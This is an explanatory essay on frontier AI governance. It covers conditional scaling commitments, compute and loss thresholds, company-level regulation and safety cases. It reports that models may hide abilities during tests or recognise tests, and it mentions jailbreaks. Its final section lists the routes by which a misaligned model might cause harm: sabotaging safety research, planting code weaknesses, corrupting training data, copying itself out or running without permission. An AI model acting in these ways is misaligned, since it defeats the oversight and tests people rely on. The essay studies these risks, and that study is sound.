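Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 120 units of effective compute (an invented number). If the test turns positive only at 120, a model could pass at 119 and reach 476 before its next test. Anthropic therefore aimed to make its tests turn positive early, at a level of ability that a model would reach with about a sixth of the dangerous compute, or 20 units in this example.

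| Margin | Test turns positive at | Last negative test, at worst | Next test | Where the model then stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | Just under 120 | Just under 480 | Almost four times past the danger point |
| Fourfold | 30 | Just under 30 | Just under 120 | Right at the danger point |
| Sixfold | 20 | Just under 20 | Just under 80 | One-third below the danger point |

A fourfold margin would be just enough if tests were instantaneous. Because they take time, Anthropic wanted the extra room to continue training safely during testing. In the worst case, with the model at 80 units, effective compute could grow by another 50% before the model became dangerous.

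The calculation assumes that the tests work as designed. If testers fail to bring out the model's full abilities, and it performs like a model with half its compute, the test will not turn positive until the model reaches 40 units. A model just below that point would reach almost 160 before the next test, well past the dangerous level of 120. It is also hard to know which test score corresponds to a sixth of the dangerous compute, especially for biological weapons, where experts disagree about which abilities matter.

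### Safeguards, delay and outside checks

Under Karnofsky's commitment, once a model has the dangerous ability, the developer may offer it only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined user from getting weapons advice. The developer must also store the model's weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them.

Both are necessary. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often "jailbreak" a model by phrasing a request to get around its training. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals altogether with a little further training, so a developer could not keep this commitment if it published the weights of a model past the threshold. Karnofsky was less sure that every threshold should rule out publication, because open models have large benefits for research and innovation.

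A developer also needs some evidence that its safeguards work. To test its protection against misuse, it can ask a "red team" of specialists to try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required that world-class experts try this and fail. Security is harder to check because a single weak point can undo many good measures, though the research organization RAND has published guidelines on the protection needed against different kinds of attacker.

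If the safeguards are not ready, the developer has to wait. In Karnofsky's example, it should neither release nor even store a model past the threshold, which in practice means pausing development when warning signs appear. Anthropic's first policy set out what would happen if a test turned positive before the next level's containment measures were ready:

1. Anthropic would pause training and investigate.
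2. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it would write a new one and update the policy before continuing.
3. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
4. If the model was already past the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

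Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Outside checking was the least developed part. Under the first policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer would report to Anthropic's board every quarter, and the board had to approve any changes. Anthropic mentioned external audits only in its tentative ideas for ASL-4. Karnofsky thought such commitments would probably need qualified outside auditors and regulation to succeed in the long run. He imagined one or two years of voluntary experiments, followed by industry standards and audits, with regulation possible from about 2026.

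### Choosing the capabilities

By late 2024 companies had published capability thresholds with little explanation of how they had chosen them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria for a good one:

- It should connect to a plausible account of how the ability could cause harm.
- The necessary safeguards should be difficult or slow to build. If they are cheap and quick, a developer can simply add them as soon as the risk seems at all plausible.
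- Without those safeguards, there should be a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial one of more than $10 billion.
- The description should be specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- Models might gain the ability fairly soon.

The damage criterion takes into account how society would respond. AI that is good at fraud, for example, might not qualify, because banks could improve their defenses after the first incidents, before losses became enormous.

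Karnofsky proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that a developer could in principle run within about a year. In one, the model would have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in practice, but the developer would have no feasible way to find out. He argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability, and act accordingly.

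Karnofsky proposed six thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons and two for cyberattacks. One of the cyber thresholds is the ability to find valuable new software vulnerabilities dramatically faster than people do now. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which relied heavily on two existing tools for breaking into computers, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. If such attacks became much more frequent and defenders could not keep up, they could cost tens of billions of dollars a year. But defenders could use the same AI to find and fix vulnerabilities, and Karnofsky considered the case for this threshold weaker than for some of the others. A developer could test for the ability by giving vulnerability researchers early access to a model and measuring how many more vulnerabilities they found.

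An AI system reaches the threshold for AI research when it can do all the work of the main research teams at a leading AI company for about the same cost. In 2024 such a team probably had a few hundred people at most. Karnofsky estimated that AI able to replace them could amount to adding hundreds of thousands of researchers. Progress might then be so fast that dangerous abilities of every kind would appear before anyone had prepared for them. He thought developers would ideally have security against well-resourced spy agencies and a plan for detecting AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes.

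For political persuasion, he suggested measuring how many votes AI could change per dollar, compared with advertising or canvassing. The right safeguard is less obvious here. If only honest campaigns obeyed a ban, dishonest ones would gain an advantage, so the best response might sometimes be to let everyone use the model.

### The case for conditions

Karnofsky and METR both expected the format to appeal to people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive, because it requires little more than testing until then. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, complained in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that people calling for an immediate pause had no coherent policy. He saw a concrete first step in commitments that allow further scaling only after suitable test results.

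A conditional rule also preserves the benefits of AI until a pause is necessary. Knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon overlaps with knowledge that helps medical researchers, so an early pause would also delay useful work. Anthropic noted that, in the meantime, a developer can use its most powerful permitted models to help build the safeguards for the next level.

Commitments can also change how a company plans. If its managers expect a model to reach a threshold in two years, they know roughly when they will need better security and can start hiring. A company that cannot sell its next model without strong safeguards also has a commercial reason to get good at building them. Anthropic hoped that if its competitors adopted the same standard, this would create a "race to the top".

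People who agree that a very dangerous model needs strong safeguards can still disagree about what counts as very dangerous. Someone who would not accept even a 1% chance of human extinction will want far lower thresholds than someone mainly worried about losing a commercial lead. If-then commitments move the argument from whether to pause to where to set the threshold, which is a more specific question but not necessarily easier to settle.

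### Whether the conditions come too late

A conditional rule allows a developer to continue until the tests turn positive, which may be very close to the danger. A highly capable model could cause harm during training or testing, before any decision about release, or deliberately do badly on the tests. METR's proposal and Anthropic's policy partly addressed this by requiring security before training and safeguards before release, and by including a safety margin in the tests. These measures are fairly convincing against theft but help much less against a model that hides its abilities, since the margin is only useful if the test results are accurate. Anthropic's first policy acknowledged that an ASL-4 model might be able to hide its abilities.

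A developer could also use up the margin quickly. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Bengio and colleagues estimated for leading models, a sixfold margin lasts about nine months. Anthropic expected ASL-4 security to need several years of advance planning. A developer that waited for a positive test before starting work would therefore either face a very long pause or be strongly tempted to decide that the test had been too cautious. Planning ahead can shorten the pause only if the developer knows what it has to build.

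That temptation is behind a second objection, that developers will reinterpret thresholds once their models reach them. As a check, some critics have proposed "retroactive" if-then commitments, based on the conditions people would have set in 2020. They point out that AI has since met, or nearly met, many of those conditions, which would surely have included a model that appeared to deceive its developers or that pretended to share their goals. These critics argue that developers should now pause until safety researchers agree on suitable safeguards and developers have put them in place. They would count near misses too, because the reason to pause is that a system might be dangerous.

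The argument is good evidence that people get used to abilities that would once have alarmed them. It is less useful for setting rules, because anyone who writes the conditions afterwards can choose ones that AI has already met. An impressive test score might have seemed alarming in 2020, but it would fail Karnofsky's first criterion if it wasn't connected to a particular harm. Apparent deception is a more serious example, because it undermines the tests that every other threshold depends on.

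Developers can leave themselves less room for reinterpretation by writing specific thresholds in advance. Anthropic's original threshold for misuse, that a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophe, left a lot of room. Karnofsky's threshold, a 10% chance for a novice with $50,000, leaves much less. Developers can also decide in advance how to treat an unclear result. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic promised either to demonstrate that a model lacked the dangerous capabilities or to act as if it had them.

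A third objection was that Anthropic had not defined ASL-4, and so had committed to a system whose most important safeguards did not exist, even on paper. Anthropic replied that anything it wrote in 2023 about such distant models would soon be out of date, and promised to define the ASL-4 capabilities and warning signs before it trained an ASL-3 model. This ensured that a definition would exist in time, but not that it would be strict. Anthropic would have to write it just when a strict definition might stop its next training run.

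### Adopting commitments early and revising them

Karnofsky generally answered complaints about vague thresholds and missing safeguards by saying that rigorous commitments were not available. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared early commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases with known faults and improves with use. Mature risk management could take decades, and companies that waited for it would probably do very little in the meantime. He therefore wanted critics to focus less on a lack of rigor and more on how often companies revised their policies and whether they resolved the questions they had left open.

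He recognized that this would be harder for governments, since every change to a law can mean a new political fight. A legislature could instead require companies to publish risk policies and submit to audits, but let the companies decide the details.

The comparison with software has an important weakness. Customers usually notice when a new version of a product is worse, and they can stop buying it. But when a company weakens a safety commitment, most of the people exposed to the extra risk are not its customers and may never hear about the change. Frequent revision therefore requires some way to distinguish corrections from unjustified weakening, and the commitments of 2023 and 2024 left that judgment mostly to the companies.

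This became a bitter dispute in 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), one critic argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change its promise at will. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the commitments to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that he had generally discussed "escape clauses" for companies whose rivals did not take part.

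His earlier papers support him on both points. METR's 2023 proposal also allowed a developer to continue if rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, as long as it openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had a much narrower exception. The company could loosen its restrictions only after consulting governments, and only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not qualify. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* had described the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy, so readers had good reason to take it as a firm promise. But the policy also allowed the board to amend it without the agreement of anyone outside Anthropic.

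## Choosing which models to oversee: training compute and its rivals

A safety commitment binds only the company that makes it. A government that wants to bind every developer of dangerous models has to define which models count as dangerous, preferably before anyone has built them. Since 2023 lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They had good reasons, but some of the most capable models now fall below the thresholds they set.

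### Why lawmakers count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for using compute to choose which models to oversee. Developers can calculate the compute for a large training run in advance, because such runs are so expensive that they are planned in detail. A cloud provider can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs. A compute threshold also lets university laboratories and small startups ignore the rule if they could never afford a run large enough to reach it. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million and one of 10^25 about $7 million, assuming cheap chip rental and leaving out staff and experiments.

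They also thought compute was hard to game. With a given set of methods, a company that trains with less compute gets a weaker model, so staying under the threshold also reduces the danger. But a company might be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much weaker.

For most language models, a simple formula gives a rough estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the learned numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

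Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. By Heim and Koessler's figures, an Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed does 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so nearly 4,000 of these chips would need a year to train the model. Real chips never run at full speed for that long, so a developer would need more chips to finish in a year.

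### The lines so far

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set the first major training compute threshold, at 10^26 operations. Developers of models above it had to notify the government, share safety test results and report how they protected their models' weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower than the American one. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times that many, which is 38% of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold if it judges the model to be as capable or influential as those above it.

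California returned to the 10^26 threshold in its 2025 law, SB 53, but limited the heavier duties to developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but California still has choices to make about which companies to cover.

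The laws also have to define which operations count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages usually took about 1% as much compute. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was about 14%. They acknowledged that these stages could improve a model as much as multiplying its pretraining compute by 5 to 20, but developers repeat them often, and counting each version would be a burden. European and Californian lawmakers nevertheless included later training.

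### Compute as a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler conceded much of this. More compute tends to improve a model's predictions, better predictions tend to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but each of these links is loose. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure) and nothing else connected the four variables, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

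Heim and Koessler disagreed with Hooker mainly about what a compute threshold is for. They wanted compute to determine which models get a closer look, and capability tests to determine most of the safeguards after that. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before doing a full risk assessment. Heim and Koessler thought Hooker had paid too little attention to this use of thresholds as an initial filter and had described existing rules inaccurately.

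False alarms are acceptable in a first filter, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some extra testing. Misses are much more serious, since a dangerous model below the threshold may get no further scrutiny. The defense of the threshold as a first filter therefore works only if dangerous models stay above it.

### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of many AI tests into a single scale of capability, which lets researchers compare models that were not run on the same tests. They estimated that training methods were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would fall below even the European threshold of 10^25 after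 about 15 months, and would take about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years.

The estimate is uncertain. The older figure of 2.5 times a year, which Bengio and colleagues took from computer vision, would put the same model at 1.6 × 10^25 operations after two years, still above the European line. Newer models may also do better on tests partly because their developers trained them with those tests in mind. And some new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A small developer would then benefit less than the average suggests.

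The strongest evidence came from a developer, Anthropic. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, adds that many took far fewer. Kaplan thought a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single training run, even if it put no limits on its own research.

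"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and one commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, noted that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations. If so, California would still count Anthropic as a frontier developer, but duties that apply to each frontier model would not cover its smaller models. The opening post also reported that Anthropic's figure includes later training, so omitting that training does not explain why the models fall below the threshold.

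Hooker's warning has held up better than Heim and Koessler's expectation that the link between compute and risk would weaken only gradually. But Heim and Koessler also advised regulators to update the thresholds, and American lawmakers did not. When California adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations in September 2025, the number was almost two years old. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could by then get about 30 times as much out of the same number of operations. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. At the same rate of progress, lowering the threshold that far would offset only about 15 months of efficiency gains.

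Repeatedly lowering the compute threshold would undermine another of its advantages, which is that it exempts developers with small budgets. Heim and Koessler noted that the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. If training methods also become six times more efficient each year, a $70 million training run would cost about $1 million two years later. A threshold lowered to keep pace would soon cover startups and university laboratories. A fixed threshold would continue to exempt them, but it would also exempt increasingly capable models.

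### Distillation and computing at the time of use

A developer can also use much less training compute by learning from someone else's model. In distillation, a large teacher model produces answers and a smaller student model trains on them. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B generates a trillion tokens for a student with 20 billion parameters. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8.1 × 10^23 operations in total, and training the student takes another 1.2 × 10^23. Even if regulators count both, the sum is less than a tenth of the European threshold, although the teacher's own training was far above it.

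A distilled model usually won't match its teacher at everything, so distillation is a better way to catch up with the frontier than to advance it. A training compute threshold may therefore still cover the first model with a new dangerous ability, but it is much less likely to cover the distilled copies that follow, which take less compute to train. This matters if one of those copies is enough to help someone make a weapon.

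Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it work on a question for longer. A model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it makes 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each and picks the best, it uses about 10,000 times as many operations, but its training compute hasn't changed. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that letting models reason for longer undermines laws that assume more pretraining is the path to more capable AI.

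Caputo also thought pretraining might be "hitting a wall", which now looks wrong. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's models improved at predicting text about seven times faster after early 2026 than in the previous years. But the problem for regulators remains, because developers are now improving pretraining, later training and reasoning at the same time. Long reasoning is also expensive, so it probably helps governments and AI companies more than lone amateurs.

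### Measuring how well a model predicts text

One alternative to counting operations is to measure what pretraining achieves. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and its "loss" is lower when it gives more probability to the tokens that actually follow. A loss of 0.69, for instance, means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one half. (Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale.)

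In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using this measure to compare developers and set shared safety standards. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. The measure reduces broad ability to one number, and a developer can calculate it before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. It may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

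Pachocki expected further transformative abilities when OpenAI's loss fell to between 0.68 and 0.7, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). According to 机器之心, an unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November 2026. Cotra and colleagues estimated that the loss of OpenAI's released models was falling by about 0.156 a year. If the unreleased models improve at the same rate, they will enter this range within about two and a half months, which leaves very little time to agree on a limit.

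Kaplan considered loss excellent for research but poor as the sole basis for a limit, because it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The figures he published, as reported by 机器之心, compare OpenAI's loss with Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
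| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was considerably more capable. The first three models have almost the same loss, but the index rises by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3. This is also evidence against Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining.

Loss is easy to game as well. A developer could change how it ends pretraining, or switch to a training method that predicts text differently, to get a worse loss without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for a good loss, so a worse one would barely hurt the developer's business.

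A limit on loss might also push developers toward smaller base models with much more intensive reinforcement learning. Kaplan thought this could be more dangerous, because intensive training magnifies any flaw in the reward. In Anthropic's audits of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. But the strongest, Claude Fable 5.2, was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, which may partly explain its good score.

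Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, as Davidmanheim pointed out, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 90 on the same passage. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.9 per token, while one that splits it into 130 has a loss of about 0.69. Regulators could correct for this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts, but the texts would have to stay secret so that developers could not train on them.

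### Measuring what the finished model can do

Tests of the finished model measure something closer to what regulators care about. A general index like the one in the table uses models' benchmark scores to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark (a set of test questions) and the ability of each model. Kaplan thought such an index would be harder to game than loss. To make its model look less capable, a company would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, and an auditor could more easily detect the misreporting.

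This overlooks models that hide their abilities. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, mention the more ordinary problems of contamination, when test questions leak into the training data, and saturation, when models score so well that a test no longer separates them. A general index could also miss a model that is average overall but unusually good at biology.

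Regulators would also need everyone to use the same index. Anthropic adapted its version from the research organization Epoch AI's index and added many private tests. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of online notes about the organization, too few results connect the two versions for their scores to be directly comparable. In Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal setup but OpenAI's models in the publicly available setup.

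The most basic limitation of capability tests is that a developer can't run them until it has trained the model, by which point someone may already have stolen it. Heim and Koessler therefore ruled them out as a first filter, but thought regulators could use them alongside compute to make sure the most capable models were caught. Kaplan's own proposal keeps loss as an early warning and adds a general index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

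Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers some of the same measures, including how much AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. For now, outsiders depend largely on the companies for these figures. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff, which would let them check the figures.

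### Regulating the company instead of the model

Another approach is to choose companies and oversee everything they do at the frontier. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this as "entity-based regulation" in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A company would come under oversight if, for instance, it spent more than a set amount on AI research and development in a year. Its obligations would not depend on the size of any one model.

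The case for a spending test has since become stronger. 机器之心 reported that Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and producing training data. A spending test would cover a company that spent billions of dollars on computing, even if it trained every model with fewer than 10^26 operations. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally, such as three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index, compared with 179.4 for its best public model.

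Revenue is easier to check than research spending but a worse guide to danger. A well-funded laboratory can train a very capable model before it has sold anything, while a large retailer may have high revenue and do no frontier research. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, therefore listed several criteria for companies alongside training compute, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million in yearly AI research spending, and more than 500 employees working on AI. It also required the company to control AI systems of a certain capability.

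Company tests are open to different kinds of gaming. A developer might split its research among subsidiaries, hand a training run to a partner, or classify research spending as ordinary operating costs. Regulators can partly prevent this by adding up the figures for all companies under common control, as competition and tax authorities often do. Company tests will still not cover a small company that cheaply distills a larger rival's model, or a criminal group that steals one. *California SB 53* (2025, ETO AGORA copy) recognizes part of this problem, noting that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

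### Looking at how people use a model

Regulators could also look at how many people use a model and what it is allowed to do. The EU already imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Heim and Koessler thought user numbers could complement compute, since a widely used model can do more damage if it fails.

The number of users is a good criterion for harms that grow with a model's popularity, such as biased answers or sudden failures in a service that many businesses depend on. It is a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, which may take only one user. It also misses models that a company uses only internally, since these have no outside users. A developer could stay under a user limit by offering its model through several products. If people can download the model and run it on their own computers, nobody may know how many users it has.

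A model's permissions may be more informative. Toh and Jain propose a scale of autonomy that runs from systems that only answer direct prompts to ones that can acquire resources, create other agents or change how they operate. A company could understate how much freedom it gives its models, so regulators would have to check the actual permissions. California is considering a trigger of this kind for AI research. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that include a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input, along with baseline standards for all AI companies.

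Since each measure misses something, lawmakers will probably need more than one, and how they combine them matters. For its heavier duties, California requires a developer to meet both the compute test and the revenue test. A company that trains a model with 10^27 operations but has $400 million in revenue avoids those duties, and so does a giant company whose models all stay just below 10^26. Toh and Jain would instead assign each system to the strictest tier that any of their measures indicates, with compute as "a floor, not a ceiling". This rule could catch both companies, but it would also bring many harmless models under scrutiny, and regulators would need enough staff to examine them.

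## Putting the burden of proof on developers: safety cases

Governments that have decided which models to oversee must still decide what to do when test results are unclear, as in Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Bengio and colleagues argued that governments could not treat powerful frontier systems as "safe unless proven unsafe", and wanted developers to make a safety case for these systems.

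### Burden, standard and default

The phrase "burden of proof" often covers three separate rules:

- who has to produce the evidence
- how strong the evidence has to be
- what happens by default if it isn't strong enough

A law can change who must produce the evidence, what happens by default, or how strong the evidence must be, and leave the others alone, as American drug regulation did. From 1938, a manufacturer had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but by default it could start selling after 60 days if the agency raised no objection. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so that a new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. Congress also raised the standard by requiring substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug works.

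Governments have the same choices with AI. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe a mild version in which developers must submit safety cases but the regulator cannot penalize them or restrict a release. They suggest it as an interim measure that would give regulators practice. Developers would have to produce the evidence, but they would still be allowed to release by default. Bengio and colleagues wanted to change that default too, and American bills from 2026 disagree on whether to do so.

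### Why passing a test may not be enough

The default matters most when a model passes an imperfect test. Suppose that 10% of new frontier models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. For 1,000 models, these invented figures give:

| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
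| Passed | 20 | 855 | 875 |

Of the 875 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, so a model that passes still has a 2.3% chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that the government will accept at most a 1% chance. With this test and limit, the developer may release the model under "safe unless shown unsafe", because the test has not shown that it is dangerous, but must hold it back under "unsafe unless shown safe", because 2.3% is above the limit.

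The developer could then gather more evidence with a second test of the same quality. Only four of the 20 dangerous models and about 812 of the safe ones would pass both tests, so the chance that a model passing both is dangerous would fall to 0.5%. But this assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. A model that hid an ability from the first test might well hide it from the second, in which case the second test would add almost no evidence.

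Weaker models can meet the limit much more easily. If only 1% of models in a less capable class are dangerous, one that passes the first test has a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, well within the limit. This arithmetic underlies Bengio and colleagues' argument that people who disagree about the future of AI could accept the rule. The same arithmetic gives developers a reason to claim that their models belong in the less capable class, so an assessor has to check that claim as well as the test result.

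### What goes into a safety case

Safety cases come from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies used to show that a system was safe by following set design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that the rules did not make companies think about the safety of the whole system. In a safety case, a company must explain why its particular system is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues find little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, though most practitioners consider them effective.

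Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the objective it claims to meet, the argument, the evidence, and the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. In their illustration, the objective is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event, because it doesn't cross any of a set of capability thresholds. The evidence includes test results, reports from outside testers, and consultations with experts on where to set the thresholds. The scope covers a model that people can use only through the developer's servers, and allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools. After that year, the developer has to write a new case.

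That objective is extremely strict. In the earlier risk assessment example, the hypothetical model with its safeguards added about 0.8 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people. It met a limit of 10,000 expected deaths a year, but it would exceed this objective almost 80,000 times over. The choice of objective can therefore matter more than anything in the argument, which is a reason for governments to set it.

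A safety case also has to justify the developer's safety framework, not just show that the developer followed it. If the framework allows the release of models below a certain threshold, the case must explain why those models are safe enough.

Someone other than the author then reviews the case. The reviewer checks whether the claims imply the conclusion and whether the evidence supports each claim, and may rerun some of the tests. For nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways, a regulator commonly has to approve the safety case before it grants a license. The reviewer must be free to reject the case, because otherwise the default of not proceeding never takes effect.

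### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four types and illustrates them with reasons to believe a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant who can't walk yet (inability), be in jail (control), or not be a person who steals (trustworthiness). Or the head of a security company might vouch that the diamond is secure (deference).

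An inability argument claims that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if people could use it without restrictions. A red team lists ways of causing harm and turns them into safe substitute tasks. The developer trains the model on human demonstrations of those tasks, to bring out any hidden ability, and checks that it still fails. But the red team may overlook a method, or users may later build tools that make the model more capable. A very advanced model might also resist the training. Clymer and colleagues rated such tests as practical and potentially strong evidence, but expected them to stop working as models improved. A model that could automate half of a large economy's mental work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

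In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model has those abilities but claims that restrictions prevent the model or its users from causing a catastrophe. The developer assumes that some of them will try as hard as they can to cause one, and has a red team look for ways around the restrictions. The argument also depends on keeping the model's weights secure.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably won't. Good behavior in tests is weak evidence for this, because real use differs from testing and a very rare input might set off behavior that no tester saw. A model might also be behaving well only until it gets a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought that ruling this out would probably require fundamental research advances.

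Deference means relying on AI advisers whose judgments about safety are at least as good as those of human decision-makers. This argument first requires showing that the advisers are trustworthy, so it has the same difficulties as the previous one.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four types in this order as models became more powerful. For biological risks, Anthropic has already had to move from arguing that its models lack dangerous capabilities to relying on its safeguards.

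The UK's AI Security Institute began a research program on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers helped write *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which shows how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The template starts from ways an attacker might use the model, derives test tasks from each, and links the results to the main claim. In 2025 the institute's researchers moved on to harder types of safety case. One paper sketched a control argument that an AI agent working inside a company could not leak sensitive data. Another sketched how training AI systems to debate each other might make a research agent honest enough to rely on, but that argument depended on solving several open research problems.

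These papers mostly describe what a developer would have to show but have not settled how to show it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) found that safety cases about AI alignment still differ significantly from established practice in the industries where safety cases originated.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed arguments of this kind about real models. It began in October 2025 with a practice version, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by its deployed models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published its first full Risk Report in February 2026 and another in August. The August report's misalignment section covers two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2". Anthropic uses both heavily for its own work and had no plans to release Model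 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The danger it considers is that a model with access to an organization's systems misuses that access in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Honest mistakes don't count. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen:

- The model deliberately does poor work on safety research in general.
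- It sabotages particular pieces of safety research.
- It plants hidden weaknesses in code for later models to use.
- It corrupts the training data of future models.
- It copies itself out of the company and operates independently.
- It keeps running inside the company without permission.
- It undermines research at other AI developers.
- It undermines decisions in major governments.

Anthropic then breaks the risk down with a formula:

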